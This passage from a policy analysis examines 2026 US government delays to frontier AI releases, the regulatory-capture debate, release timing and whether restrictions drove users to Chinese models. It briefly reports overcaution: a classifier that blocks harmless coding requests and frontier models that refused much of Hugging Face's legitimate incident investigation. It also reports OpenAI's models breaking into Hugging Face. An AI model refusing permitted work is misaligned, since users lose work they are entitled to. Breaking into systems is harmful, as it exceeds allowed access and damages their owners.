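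Sacks's warning about China applies most strongly to the 60- to 90-day wait. The wait equals roughly a fifth to a half of the lead he claims, and it would apply to development itself. Engineers could keep working without the new model's help, so they would lose less than 60 to 90 days of progress. But that help is becoming more valuable, and the wait would recur with each new model. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's answer is that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Whether the wait is an acceptable risk therefore depends on how well those other measures work.

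### Whether Amodei's plan is regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture". In October 2025, he had already called Anthropic's approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). This time he gave an economic reason, writing in a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

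Fixed costs fall harder on small firms. Suppose assessments and audits cost $10 million a year. That would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly running at $65 billion a year in August, but 20% of revenue for a startup that brings in $50 million.

But that only matters if the startup has to comply. Anthropic's June proposal covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). A small company would be exempt however powerful its model was. For a company at the revenue threshold, the same $10 million would be 2% of revenue, a burden it could survive. Sacks's point about small custom models therefore doesn't apply to the June proposal, and it wouldn't apply to a law based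 on the November outline if Congress kept similar thresholds.

His argument is stronger when applied to well-funded challengers. A young company that spends more than $1 billion on research before it earns much would be covered, and such companies are probably the most likely to threaten Anthropic. A uniform 90-day waiting period could also protect Anthropic's lead, because no covered company would gain on it during the wait, although exempt companies might.

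Amodei's position on state law and liability is evidence against regulatory capture. An established firm trying to protect itself would normally want one federal law that overrides the states and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he says complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Both policies would leave Anthropic more exposed to regulation or lawsuits, though extra state rules could also burden its covered competitors.

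Amodei still has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but does not trust Amodei to design it, since he heads the company leading the race. His interest is a good reason to let others write the law and to check its thresholds, but it does not show that mandatory testing is a bad idea.

Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that rules and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence of how many AI developers would survive, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. Exempting small developers also has a drawback, since safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen note. A more generous exemption would weaken the charge of regulatory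 capture but leave more of that risk unaddressed.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability would spare startups the cost of reviews, and the threat of damages might make developers more careful. But courts usually act after the harm, and a small developer might not be able to pay for a disaster. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

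### What a charge of overregulation has to show

Anyone who alleges overregulation has to identify a harm, show that the government caused it, say what benefit the public would lose or keep without the intervention, and name a feasible alternative. The restriction on GPT-5.6 shows how hard this can be even in a fairly simple case.

The delay kept most customers from using the model for about 12 days. A critic would still have to say how much harm that did, since a delay matters more to a hospital repairing its software than to someone drafting emails.

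Sam Altman publicly attributed the limited preview to the government's request. Other delays are harder to attribute. OpenAI's two-week training pause followed its own security failure, so critics cannot blame it on federal review.

The benefit is the hardest part to judge. Early access may have given selected organisations time to fix flaws before attackers could use the model, but officials have published no evidence that it did. GPT-5.5 was already on sale and had strong hacking skills, so the restriction could only have reduced any extra danger from GPT-5.6. Critics cannot assume there was none just because the government has not explained it.

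Loesel's alternative is voluntary testing at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, starting a few weeks before release. This might have kept most of the security benefit of the GPT-5.6 restriction with fewer drawbacks, but only if the centre had enough staff to finish its tests on time and companies cooperated. Amodei doubts that every developer would: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

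## Whether government review slowed American developers

Government action kept Fable 5 from the public for 19 days in the summer of 2026 and GPT-5.6 for 13. These are the best-documented federal delays to a general release, though developers have voluntarily held models back for longer. RANE warned on June 29, while both models were still restricted, that such limits threatened to slow American innovation. The releases that followed allow a partial test of that forecast.

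### How long each model waited

The government delayed a model only if the developer would otherwise have released it sooner. Developers also hold models back for their own reasons, such as safety testing or a shortage of computing power, so the table lists those delays separately. All dates are in 2026.

| Model | Announced or first released | Restriction | General release | Government delay | Developer's own delay or limits |
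|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | Export order, June 12 to 30 | June 9, and again July 1 | 19 days offline | Caps on subscribers' use after July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | Same order, partly lifted June 26 | None; selected users only | 14 days for approved US organisations, longer for others | Limited to selected defenders from the start |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | About 20 companies, at the White House's request | July 9 | 13 days | Several weeks of safety testing before the announcement |
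| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Not known | September 1 | Not known | Not known |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Selected organisations first | From September 4, for paying users | Not known | Up to 27 days of extra testing; strongest cyber functions still limited |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | Selected users first | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18 | Not known | November 18 | Not known | Not known |
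| Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra | By mid-November | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Government review may have slowed American developers without the public knowing. The framework for voluntary review is secret, and a developer can give officials a model up to 30 days before release without telling its customers.

Two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the science adviser, made the GPT-5.6 request. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that officials approved each of the 20 or so early users by name. The Commerce Department cleared the public launch after its testing centre ran more tests, according to The Decoder.

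The figure of 13 days is right only if OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-5.6 for everyone on June 26. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the announcement, and if those talks pushed the announcement back, the true delay was longer. The delay was shorter if OpenAI would have started with a small preview anyway, as it did with its next model. The company did object, and RANE quotes it as saying that government access of this kind should not become "the long-term default".

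Customers went without a better tool for those 13 days. Sam Altman said Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was 54% more token-efficient on programming tasks that a model carries out by itself (Quartz, 2026). If that figure is accurate, Sol needs about 35% fewer tokens for the same job. That saving matters to a company that runs such tasks all day, but hardly to an occasional user.

The delay to Fable 5 is easier to measure, because Anthropic was already selling the model when the order arrived. But Anthropic caused some of the disruption that followed. After July 1, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and the company kept changing the date it would drop the model from their plans. On July 12, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was "winning users simply due to the uncertainty that surrounds Fable access". Anthropic had attributed the limits to a shortage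 of computing power, so critics should not blame the export order for all of those lost users.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a developer delaying itself. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is the top level of the company's safety policy, which a model reaches if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused some internal work, isolated its test environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools.

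OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on September 3, 27 days after the warning, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Microsoft's cloud service also began with a limited access programme, which Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra*. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got the model a day after the launch, though not in the ordinary chat window, according to Notebookcheck. Only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities, a limit that Fried (2026) reported two days before the launch in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

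Government agencies were due to help test Astra, so an official review may have taken place during the same four weeks. If OpenAI needed 27 days for its own tests, a 20-day official review that began at the same time would have added no delay, and a 30-day review would have added three days. The government's share of a delay can therefore be much smaller than the length of its review, at least when the developer would have done careful testing anyway.

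Anthropic was cautious for even longer, waiting 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview on April 7 to offer ordinary customers a model of that class, Fable 5. In the last month of that period, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against hacking.

### A 30-day wait and a lead of six to nine months

David Sacks claims a US lead over China of six to nine months, or about 180 to 270 days. A full 30-day review equals 11 to 17 percent of that lead, and the 90 days in the May draft of Trump's order would have equalled a third to a half. The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 equalled 5 to 7 percent of the lead, and Fable 5's 19 days offline equalled 7 to 11 percent.

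These percentages measure how much later customers get one model. The country could also lose that much of its technical lead, depending on what the developer's engineers do during the review.

Suppose a company needs 90 days to develop each model and every review takes 30. The company can release a model every 90 days if its engineers start the next one during each review, but only every 120 days if they have to wait for clearance.

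| Release | No review | Work continues during review | Next model waits for clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 240 |
| Third | Day 270 | Day 300 | Day 360 |
| Fourth | Day 360 | Day 390 | Day 480 |

If each model takes *D* days to develop and *R* days to review, model number *n* comes out on day *nD* + *R* when developers work on the next model during review, and on day *n*(*D* + *R*) when they have to wait for review to finish. Review delays every model by *R* days in the first case, but in the second the delay is *nR* days and grows with each release.

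By the fourth model, the company that has to wait is 120 days late, which is 44 to 67 percent of a six-to-nine-month lead. A rival that kept up its own pace would close a six-month lead after six models, or about two years, and a nine-month lead after nine models, or about three years.

The federal review seems much closer to the case where work continues. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. By that stage most development is over, and no reported term of the framework stops a company from starting on its next model.

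One reported term could still make the delay accumulate somewhat. During the review, submitted models are to stay in high-security environments where "employees would be limited from accessing" them. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some use of their best model while officials examine it. Engineers who rely on that model to write code would work more slowly on its successor. A 20 percent slowdown over 30 days would add six days per model, making the fourth release 48 days late instead of 30. The 20 percent figure is only an illustration, but the actual slowdown will probably grow as models do more of the work.

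OpenAI also almost certainly kept working on Astra while GPT-5.6 was under restriction. It was testing Astra by August 7, which was 29 days after GPT-5.6 went on general release. Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, and OpenAI could hardly have started and finished that run in 29 days.

A late release may also shrink America's lead by less than the length of the delay, because foreign developers who train their models on the outputs of American ones have to wait for the release too. American customers still get the model later.

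### Releases and investment after June

American companies kept releasing models at a fast pace after the government stepped in. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch. Google DeepMind then sped up its releases. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

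Judging by its release dates before and after the government's request, OpenAI appears to have become faster once the review was over. GPT-5.5 was on general sale by April 30. GPT-5.6 reached the public at least 70 days later, on July 9, and Astra reached Plus subscribers 57 days after that.

The restriction makes OpenAI's pace look quicker than it was when measured from July onwards, because delaying one release lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it by the same amount. If GPT-5.6 had been released to everyone on June 26, the gap before it would have been at least 57 days and the gap after it 70.

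The count of Google's models has the same problem. If each of the four had spent 30 days with government reviewers while Google kept working, all four would still have come out within seven weeks of each other, but a month later. A constant delay does not change the pace of releases, so a fast pace cannot show that reviews caused no delay. It is evidence against the worse possibility that each model had to clear a long review before work on the next could begin.

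There are other reasons not to read too much into a busy autumn:

- Much of the work behind an autumn release began before June, when no review existed.
- A count gives a minor update the same weight as a major advance. It also treats a limited launch as a full one, and Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it appeared.
- Better tools may have sped up development enough to hide a modest delay. OpenAI used other models in a significant role to supervise Astra's training, which it had not done before.
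- Nobody can count the products that companies never launched. A startup that gave up on a model because it could not find out whether the government would want to review it would leave no trace in a list of releases.

A review can also make a product worse without delaying it. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June to satisfy the government blocks harmless programming requests more often, and it continued to do so after Fable 5 came back.

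A slower pace of releases would not by itself prove that government review slowed a developer. In September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI was releasing models less often than its rivals and the developers of open-weight models. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks that summer after the break-in at Hugging Face. That pause was longer than the government's hold on GPT-5.6, and it stopped development as well as sales.

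Evidence on investment consists mostly of individual decisions. In early August, the week companies met officials about the framework, Nolan reported that Anthropic was hiring a team to design its own chips. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which plans to use AI to automate scientific research. It had raised seed money from several investors, including Google's parent company. All of them invested knowing that the government had taken a commercial model offline in June.

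But these projects should take years to pay off, so a wait of two or three weeks was unlikely to stop them. Spending on computing power also reacts slowly, because a company has to order chips and build data centres long before it can train on them. The machines behind Astra therefore mostly reflect decisions from before June. If review discourages investment, the effect should appear first in new contracts and in funding for companies about to release their first frontier model. A fall in either could also have other causes, such as higher interest rates or a shortage of chips.

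Developers could largely settle whether government review slowed them by publishing the dates when each model was ready to launch, when officials received it and when officials finished reviewing it. The time between the first date and the actual launch would be the total delay, and the other two dates would show how much of it the review could have caused.

### What state frontier laws cost

State laws impose a different kind of burden. According to the law firm Pillsbury, California and New York have begun to impose governance, transparency and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, including requirements to assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.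 New York's RAISE Act, which has similar duties, is due to take effect in January 2027.

Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model. The main burden is therefore staff time and legal fees, and the laws delay a release only if the paperwork is unfinished on launch day.

Pillsbury lists the duties but does not estimate their cost. Nobody can have measured the cost of complying with the RAISE Act yet, because companies do not have to comply until January. Any figure is a forecast, perhaps adjusted for what companies have spent on preparation.

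SB 53 has been in force long enough for its cost to be measured, but a fair estimate would count only the work that a company does because of the law. OpenAI wrote the first version of its safety policy in 2023, two years before California passed SB 53, and it slowed Astra in August under that policy, so the full cost of its safety testing should not be attributed to the law. The law's share is the cost of documenting existing tests publicly, meeting the state's reporting deadlines, and running any tests the company would otherwise have skipped. A developer with no safety policy of its own would have to spend more, both in total and because of the law.

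The same reasoning applies to the complaint that every state will write its own rules. A second law costs a company less than the first if it can reuse its reports, and more if the two states define an incident differently or set different deadlines. Pillsbury mentions a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws. The bill would save developers the cost of those differences, but their total costs would depend on what the federal framework required.

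Predictions about the federal review need the same caution. In June, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advised developers to allow up to 30 days in their launch plans and warned customers to prepare for possible delays. It also said companies would probably need staff with security clearances. The advice was sensible, but Skadden sells advice on such rules and so had some reason to stress the burden. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute predicted in August that the administration would produce "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The framework's secrecy supports "arbitrary", but testing "burdensome" requires figures for staff time and lost sales, and the companies that have been through a review hold those figures.

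## The argument that restrictions send users to foreign models

Restrictions on American models could cost the United States customers as well as time. RANE warned in June that they could help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. That would be a case of substitution, meaning a user's move from one model to another for the same work. The argument has four premises:

1. Restrictions make American models unavailable, or unreliable enough that buyers prepare to lose them.
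2. Affected users switch instead of waiting or choosing another American model.
3. The replacement is foreign, and critics usually mean Chinese.
4. The switch lasts after the restriction ends.

The effect shrinks quickly if any premise holds for only some users. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies lose access to a model, half of them wait, and four-fifths of the rest choose another American one. That leaves ten with a foreign model, and if half of those later come back, the lasting loss is five. The starting number could be far larger, though, because companies that lost nothing may still decide that American models are risky.

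### Two warnings with different remedies

Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly made this argument in an August 3, 2026, letter to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles. In the letter, which Gillibrand's office published, they reason that customers who cannot predict when officials will suspend a model "will plan around that uncertainty". Some may keep American models out of critical work, and allies may doubt that the models will be available when needed. Chinese models are cheap and easy to deploy, so buyers may adopt them as a hedge. The senators add that uncertainty could also drive users away indirectly, if American developers who are unsure what officials want make their models too cautious to be useful.

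The senators cite two events. After the June 12 export order, the share price of a Chinese developer on the Entity List roughly doubled. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations with which trade in controlled items requires a licence. The senators do not name the company, but it was probably Z.ai, which announced a strong open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on June 16. Investors therefore had two reasons to buy that week, and either way they were betting on what users would do later.

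In the other event, a user did switch to a foreign model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American frontier models refused too much of the work. Those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, and the senators give no evidence that government pressure had tightened them. Such pressure could plausibly have contributed, though, since the June order did lead Anthropic to make Fable 5's safeguards stricter.

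The senators accept that some restrictions may be justified. They want the administration to work with Congress to put a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" into law, and they asked what notice and appeal a restricted company would get. They also asked officials to assess whether the actions against Anthropic and OpenAI could encourage adoption of Chinese models. In a blunter statement from her office, Senator Gillibrand accused the administration of "pushing the world to Chinese alternatives" while failing to address security risks.

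David Sacks had given a similar warning in late June, after the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. He wrote on X that Trump had chosen a pro-innovation strategy and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. He returned to the subject on July 17, the day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his complaint that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

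Kimi K3's quality is poor evidence for that complaint, because Moonshot almost certainly began developing it before the June restrictions. The restrictions could only have affected how many customers were looking for an alternative when Moonshot released the model.

Sacks proposes "permissionless innovation", with the government addressing risks "in a targeted way". The senators would let officials restrict a dangerous model under rules known in advance, while Sacks thinks the government shouldn't require approval at all. They disagree partly about why buyers would leave. If buyers mainly fear surprises, a published 30-day review should drive few of them away, and the senators' law would help. But buyers who want the best model immediately will leave even if the wait is predictable. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, was closer to the senators. He told Axios that he supported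 clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

### Where the premises are weak

The June restrictions were short and affected few models. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and nobody outside OpenAI's small preview could have come to depend on GPT-5.6. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the order, cites the research firm Forrester's point that large companies had barely begun to build on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days. But buyers also care about what might happen next. Marc Warner, Accenture's chief technology officer, told Birchall (2026), in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously "until this weekend". The first premise is therefore stronger as a claim about fear of future orders than about the disruption in June.

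Users who did not want to wait had American alternatives. GPT-5.5 was on sale throughout June, and by July Simon Willison thought OpenAI was winning users from Anthropic. Such a switch hurts Anthropic but keeps the customer with an American developer. It does not remove the political risk, however, because the government asked OpenAI for a limit within two weeks of restricting Anthropic. Buyers who want to avoid that risk need a model that the US government cannot shut off.

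That model does not have to be Chinese. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, told Fortune (2026) that customers can run Cohere's models in their own data centres, where the company cannot revoke service. A downloaded copy of an American open-weight model would serve the same purpose.

The difficulty is finding a good enough alternative. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, conceded after the order that "we do not yet own the best language models", The Next Web reported. Marchandon's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* quotes Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, as saying that "now there are only Chinese models in open source". That is an exaggeration, since Nvidia's Nemotron models, which Siemens uses, are also open. But a buyer who wants the strongest model it can run itself will often end up with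 a Chinese one.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because users can sometimes switch back as easily as they left. Many developers use a routing platform such as OpenRouter, which sends their requests to many companies' models through one connection, so they may only have to change a model's name in their code. Companies that have adapted an open model to their own data and built tools around it have more reason to keep using it.

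Beijing could also interrupt the supply of Chinese models. In July, Fortune (2026) cited a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. Downloaded copies would still run, but their users could lose access to later versions and fall behind competitors who had them.

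### Bresnick's reply that cost comes first

Some users would have moved to Chinese models even without restrictions. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the senators overlook what attracts most of these users. "Cost and fine-tunability are the drivers of Chinese AI adoption," he told Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Fine-tuning means training a model further to do a particular job better, and a company that has the model's weights can have its own engineers do it. Bresnick blamed the shift on the premium that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge for their most capable models, which many companies do not need.

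He agreed that unpredictability makes matters worse. He said Trump's "helter-skelter approach" has a chilling effect on the American industry and helps China present itself as the responsible supplier of cheap, open models. But he called China unpredictable too. A company such as DoorDash or Airbnb might build part of its software around Chinese models and then find that Beijing had stopped the updates.

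DoorDash's plans fit his explanation well. Its leadership intends to move routine analytics to Chinese open-weight models, which are much cheaper, and keep the most sensitive work with an American provider, where an American order could still disrupt it. A company that mainly feared a sudden shutdown would first look for a backup for the work it most needed to keep running.

Individual developers have made similar choices. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Firefox maker Mozilla, switched to Moonshot's Kimi. *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) presents him as one of several Americans who care more about whether a model does the job than about which country it comes from.

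Cost and restrictions can also work together. Low prices let companies keep a Chinese model in reserve at little expense, and a restriction may push a company to try one it had ignored. The company may then stay because its bills are lower, even though the restriction determined when it switched.

Bresnick's own remedy is for American developers to compete with Chinese ones on openness and cost. Making government review clearer, or ending it, would do little to close the gaps in either area.

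### Customers outside the United States

Foreign buyers have more reason to switch models than American buyers, because Lutnick's June order targeted foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos. The commercial stakes are also large. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, argued in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that the companies building American data centres are counting on a worldwide market.

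Many governments responded by asking for the models back. DW reported that Britain requested an exemption, which the United States refused, and that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access at the G7 summit. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron explored ways to supply the models through trusted partners. The European Union also negotiated over access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). These responses count against the second premise, at least in the short run.

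Other responses were statements of concern that did not commit anyone to a purchase. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney as saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option." South Korea's science ministry discussed the controls on June 15, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that Korean experts urged the country to hedge and develop its own foundation model.

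Suppliers also reported more interest. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* reports that Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, described a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses, and many from governments. But these enquiries may not lead to contracts, and Cohere benefits from telling people that demand is strong.

The French government made the decision most clearly connected to the fear of a cut-off. On June 16 it announced that the French company ChapsVision would replace the American company Palantir as the domestic intelligence agency's supplier of data analysis tools. Euronews (2026) reported that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu did not want to depend on partners "able to turn off the tap of access". Landauro reports in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* that the change will probably take several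 years and that Palantir's contract remains in force. France also still depends on foreign models, because ChapsVision uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba alongside Mistral's.

Other European moves had started before the order:

- **Civil service.** France is giving one million civil servants an assistant that runs on Mistral's models, after a trial with 10,000, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*. The partnership already appeared in Mistral's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) in April.
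- **EU policy.** The European Commission published its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology on June 3, nine days before the order. The European Parliament had also replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, as Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, notes.
- **Large companies.** Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision told Marchandon in June that they already mixed American, Chinese and European models. Siemens used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, while Renault said it was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way.

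Marchandon reports that the restrictions were pushing large European companies to spread their risk faster. Orange said the restrictions had made clear the need for AI that nobody could switch off "on a whim". The company saw little danger in running a Chinese model on European machines, and compared it to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. Orange and Renault also worried about the rising cost of tokens. Birchall cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of organisations said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty in deciding where to run AI. Experts quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* thought that most European businesses choose a provider on performance and value for money.

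The Saudi AI company HUMAIN made two large deals with non-Chinese developers. In July, it agreed to supply Cohere with at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity from late 2027, and the two will develop Arabic-language models together, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Humain, Cohere Launch Strategic Partnership to Expand AI Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia*. On August 24, Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with HUMAIN worth hundreds of millions of euros.

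Neither deal is clearly connected to the June order. Mistral's announcement does not mention it, and Semafor's *Saudi AI champion HUMAIN to supply compute to Canada startup Cohere* (2026) links the Cohere deal to improving relations between Canada and Saudi Arabia. The Washington Institute reports that Saudi companies also signed agreements with the Chinese suppliers BytePlus and Tencent Cloud, while Amazon and other American companies won Saudi business. In the United Arab Emirates, the technology company G42 gained permission in July to import advanced American chips without individual licences, according to Middle East AI News' *This week’s top stories* (2026). Gulf buyers were adding suppliers from several countries while their ties to the United States deepened.

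These decisions are better evidence of diversification than of a move to Chinese models. They probably understate the use of Chinese models, though, because a company can download one without signing a contract or announcing it.

### What to look for in the data

The explanations predict different patterns of use, which the table sets out.

| Observation | Restrictions are the main cause | Restrictions are a minor cause | Restrictions are not a cause |
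|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Foreign models gain users soon after June 12 and June 26, well above the earlier trend | Growth starts before June and speeds up slightly afterwards | Growth follows new models and price cuts, with no change after the restrictions |
| Which users switch | Mainly those who lost access or fear losing it, especially outside the United States | Mainly those with large bills, with a somewhat higher share abroad | Those with large bills, whether or not a restriction affected them |
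| Which models they leave | Fable 5 first, then other leading closed American models | Mostly expensive models used for routine work, plus some use of Fable 5 | Whichever models are poor value for the task |
| Whether they return | Many stay away after July 1 because they fear another order | Most Fable 5 users return, except those who found a cheaper model good enough | Price and quality decide, and restored access makes no difference |

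Comparing American and foreign users would help separate the effect of losing access from the effect of fearing another loss. Both groups lost Fable 5 for the same period, but foreigners had more reason to expect another cut-off. If foreign users stayed away in much greater numbers after July 1, and prices and available models were similar for both groups, distrust of Washington would be a likely explanation.

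The timing is harder to interpret because Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 four days after the order. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, traffic to Z.ai's older model on OpenRouter stayed below its usual level for the first three days after the order and jumped only on June 16, the day of the announcement. That suggests the new release attracted more users to Z.ai than the order did, although many companies would have needed more than three days to choose a replacement.

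## What usage and spending data show

Chinese models made nearly half of their gains among American companies on OpenRouter, and possibly much more, before the June restrictions. American developers still received most of the money that businesses spent on AI in November. Both findings come from records that cover only part of the market. The most quoted records count tokens, which are a poor measure of spending because Chinese models' tokens are usually so cheap.

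### What each source counts and misses

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, whole traffic | Tokens from all the platform's customers worldwide | Direct purchases from developers, cloud services, models on customers' own machines, consumer apps |
| OpenRouter, American companies | The same tokens, for US companies only | The same, plus foreign buyers |
| Hugging Face | Downloads of open-weight models | Closed models, and whether anyone uses the copy |
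| Ramp AI Index | Payments for AI by US businesses that are Ramp customers | Foreign buyers, free use, models that companies run themselves |
| Developers' revenue | Money from customers everywhere | Why customers came or left |

OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to change models. The platform's figures also exclude purchases made directly from developers, such as a bank buying Claude from Anthropic. This is one reason Yicai Global warns in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) against treating the figures as global market share.

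Token counts also give heavy weight to software agents, because agents resend earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step. The average agent request contained 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for a human request, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November, up from 19% in December 2025. A company can therefore shift more tokens by moving one busy agent to a Chinese model than by moving an office of people who type questions.

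News reports often confuse OpenRouter's total traffic with the traffic from American companies. In late February, Chinese models accounted for 61% of all traffic (Gülen, 2026), but their share among American companies had only just passed 30%.

Download counts have a different weakness, because one company may download a model once and run it for a million requests, while another downloads it ten times for tests. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) cites a Hugging Face study in which Chinese models made up 41% of downloads. The study dates from March 16, before the restrictions, so it is useful as a baseline but doesn't cover what followed.

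Ramp is a financial technology company that sees what its business customers pay for. Its AI index covered more than 70,000 American businesses in July, skewed towards smaller ones, according to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), a Chinese news report. By autumn it covered more than 85,000. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid anything for AI that month, so a firm that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $2 million.

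Payment records can also miss a company's switch to a Chinese model. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August, Thomson Reuters announced an in-house model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, for document review that it used to run on Claude. Payment records would show a change like that as lower spending on Claude, with no matching purchase of a Chinese model.

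### The timing test for American companies

The figures for American companies come from several news reports that draw on OpenRouter's data. Quartz and Human Progress' *Chinese AI Models Are Gaining Ground with US Companies* repeat figures CNBC published in early July. Benzinga's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals* takes its mid-July figures from The Kobeissi Letter, a market commentary. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate published within days of the mid-July figures.

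| Period | Chinese share of American companies' tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | Quartz |
| Twelve months to early February 2026 | 11% on average | Quartz |
| Every week from February 8 to about the end of June | Above 30%, with a peak of 46% | Human Progress |
| First week of July | 63% | Benzinga |
| Mid-July | 58% | Benzinga |
| Late July | Roughly 60% | eWeek |

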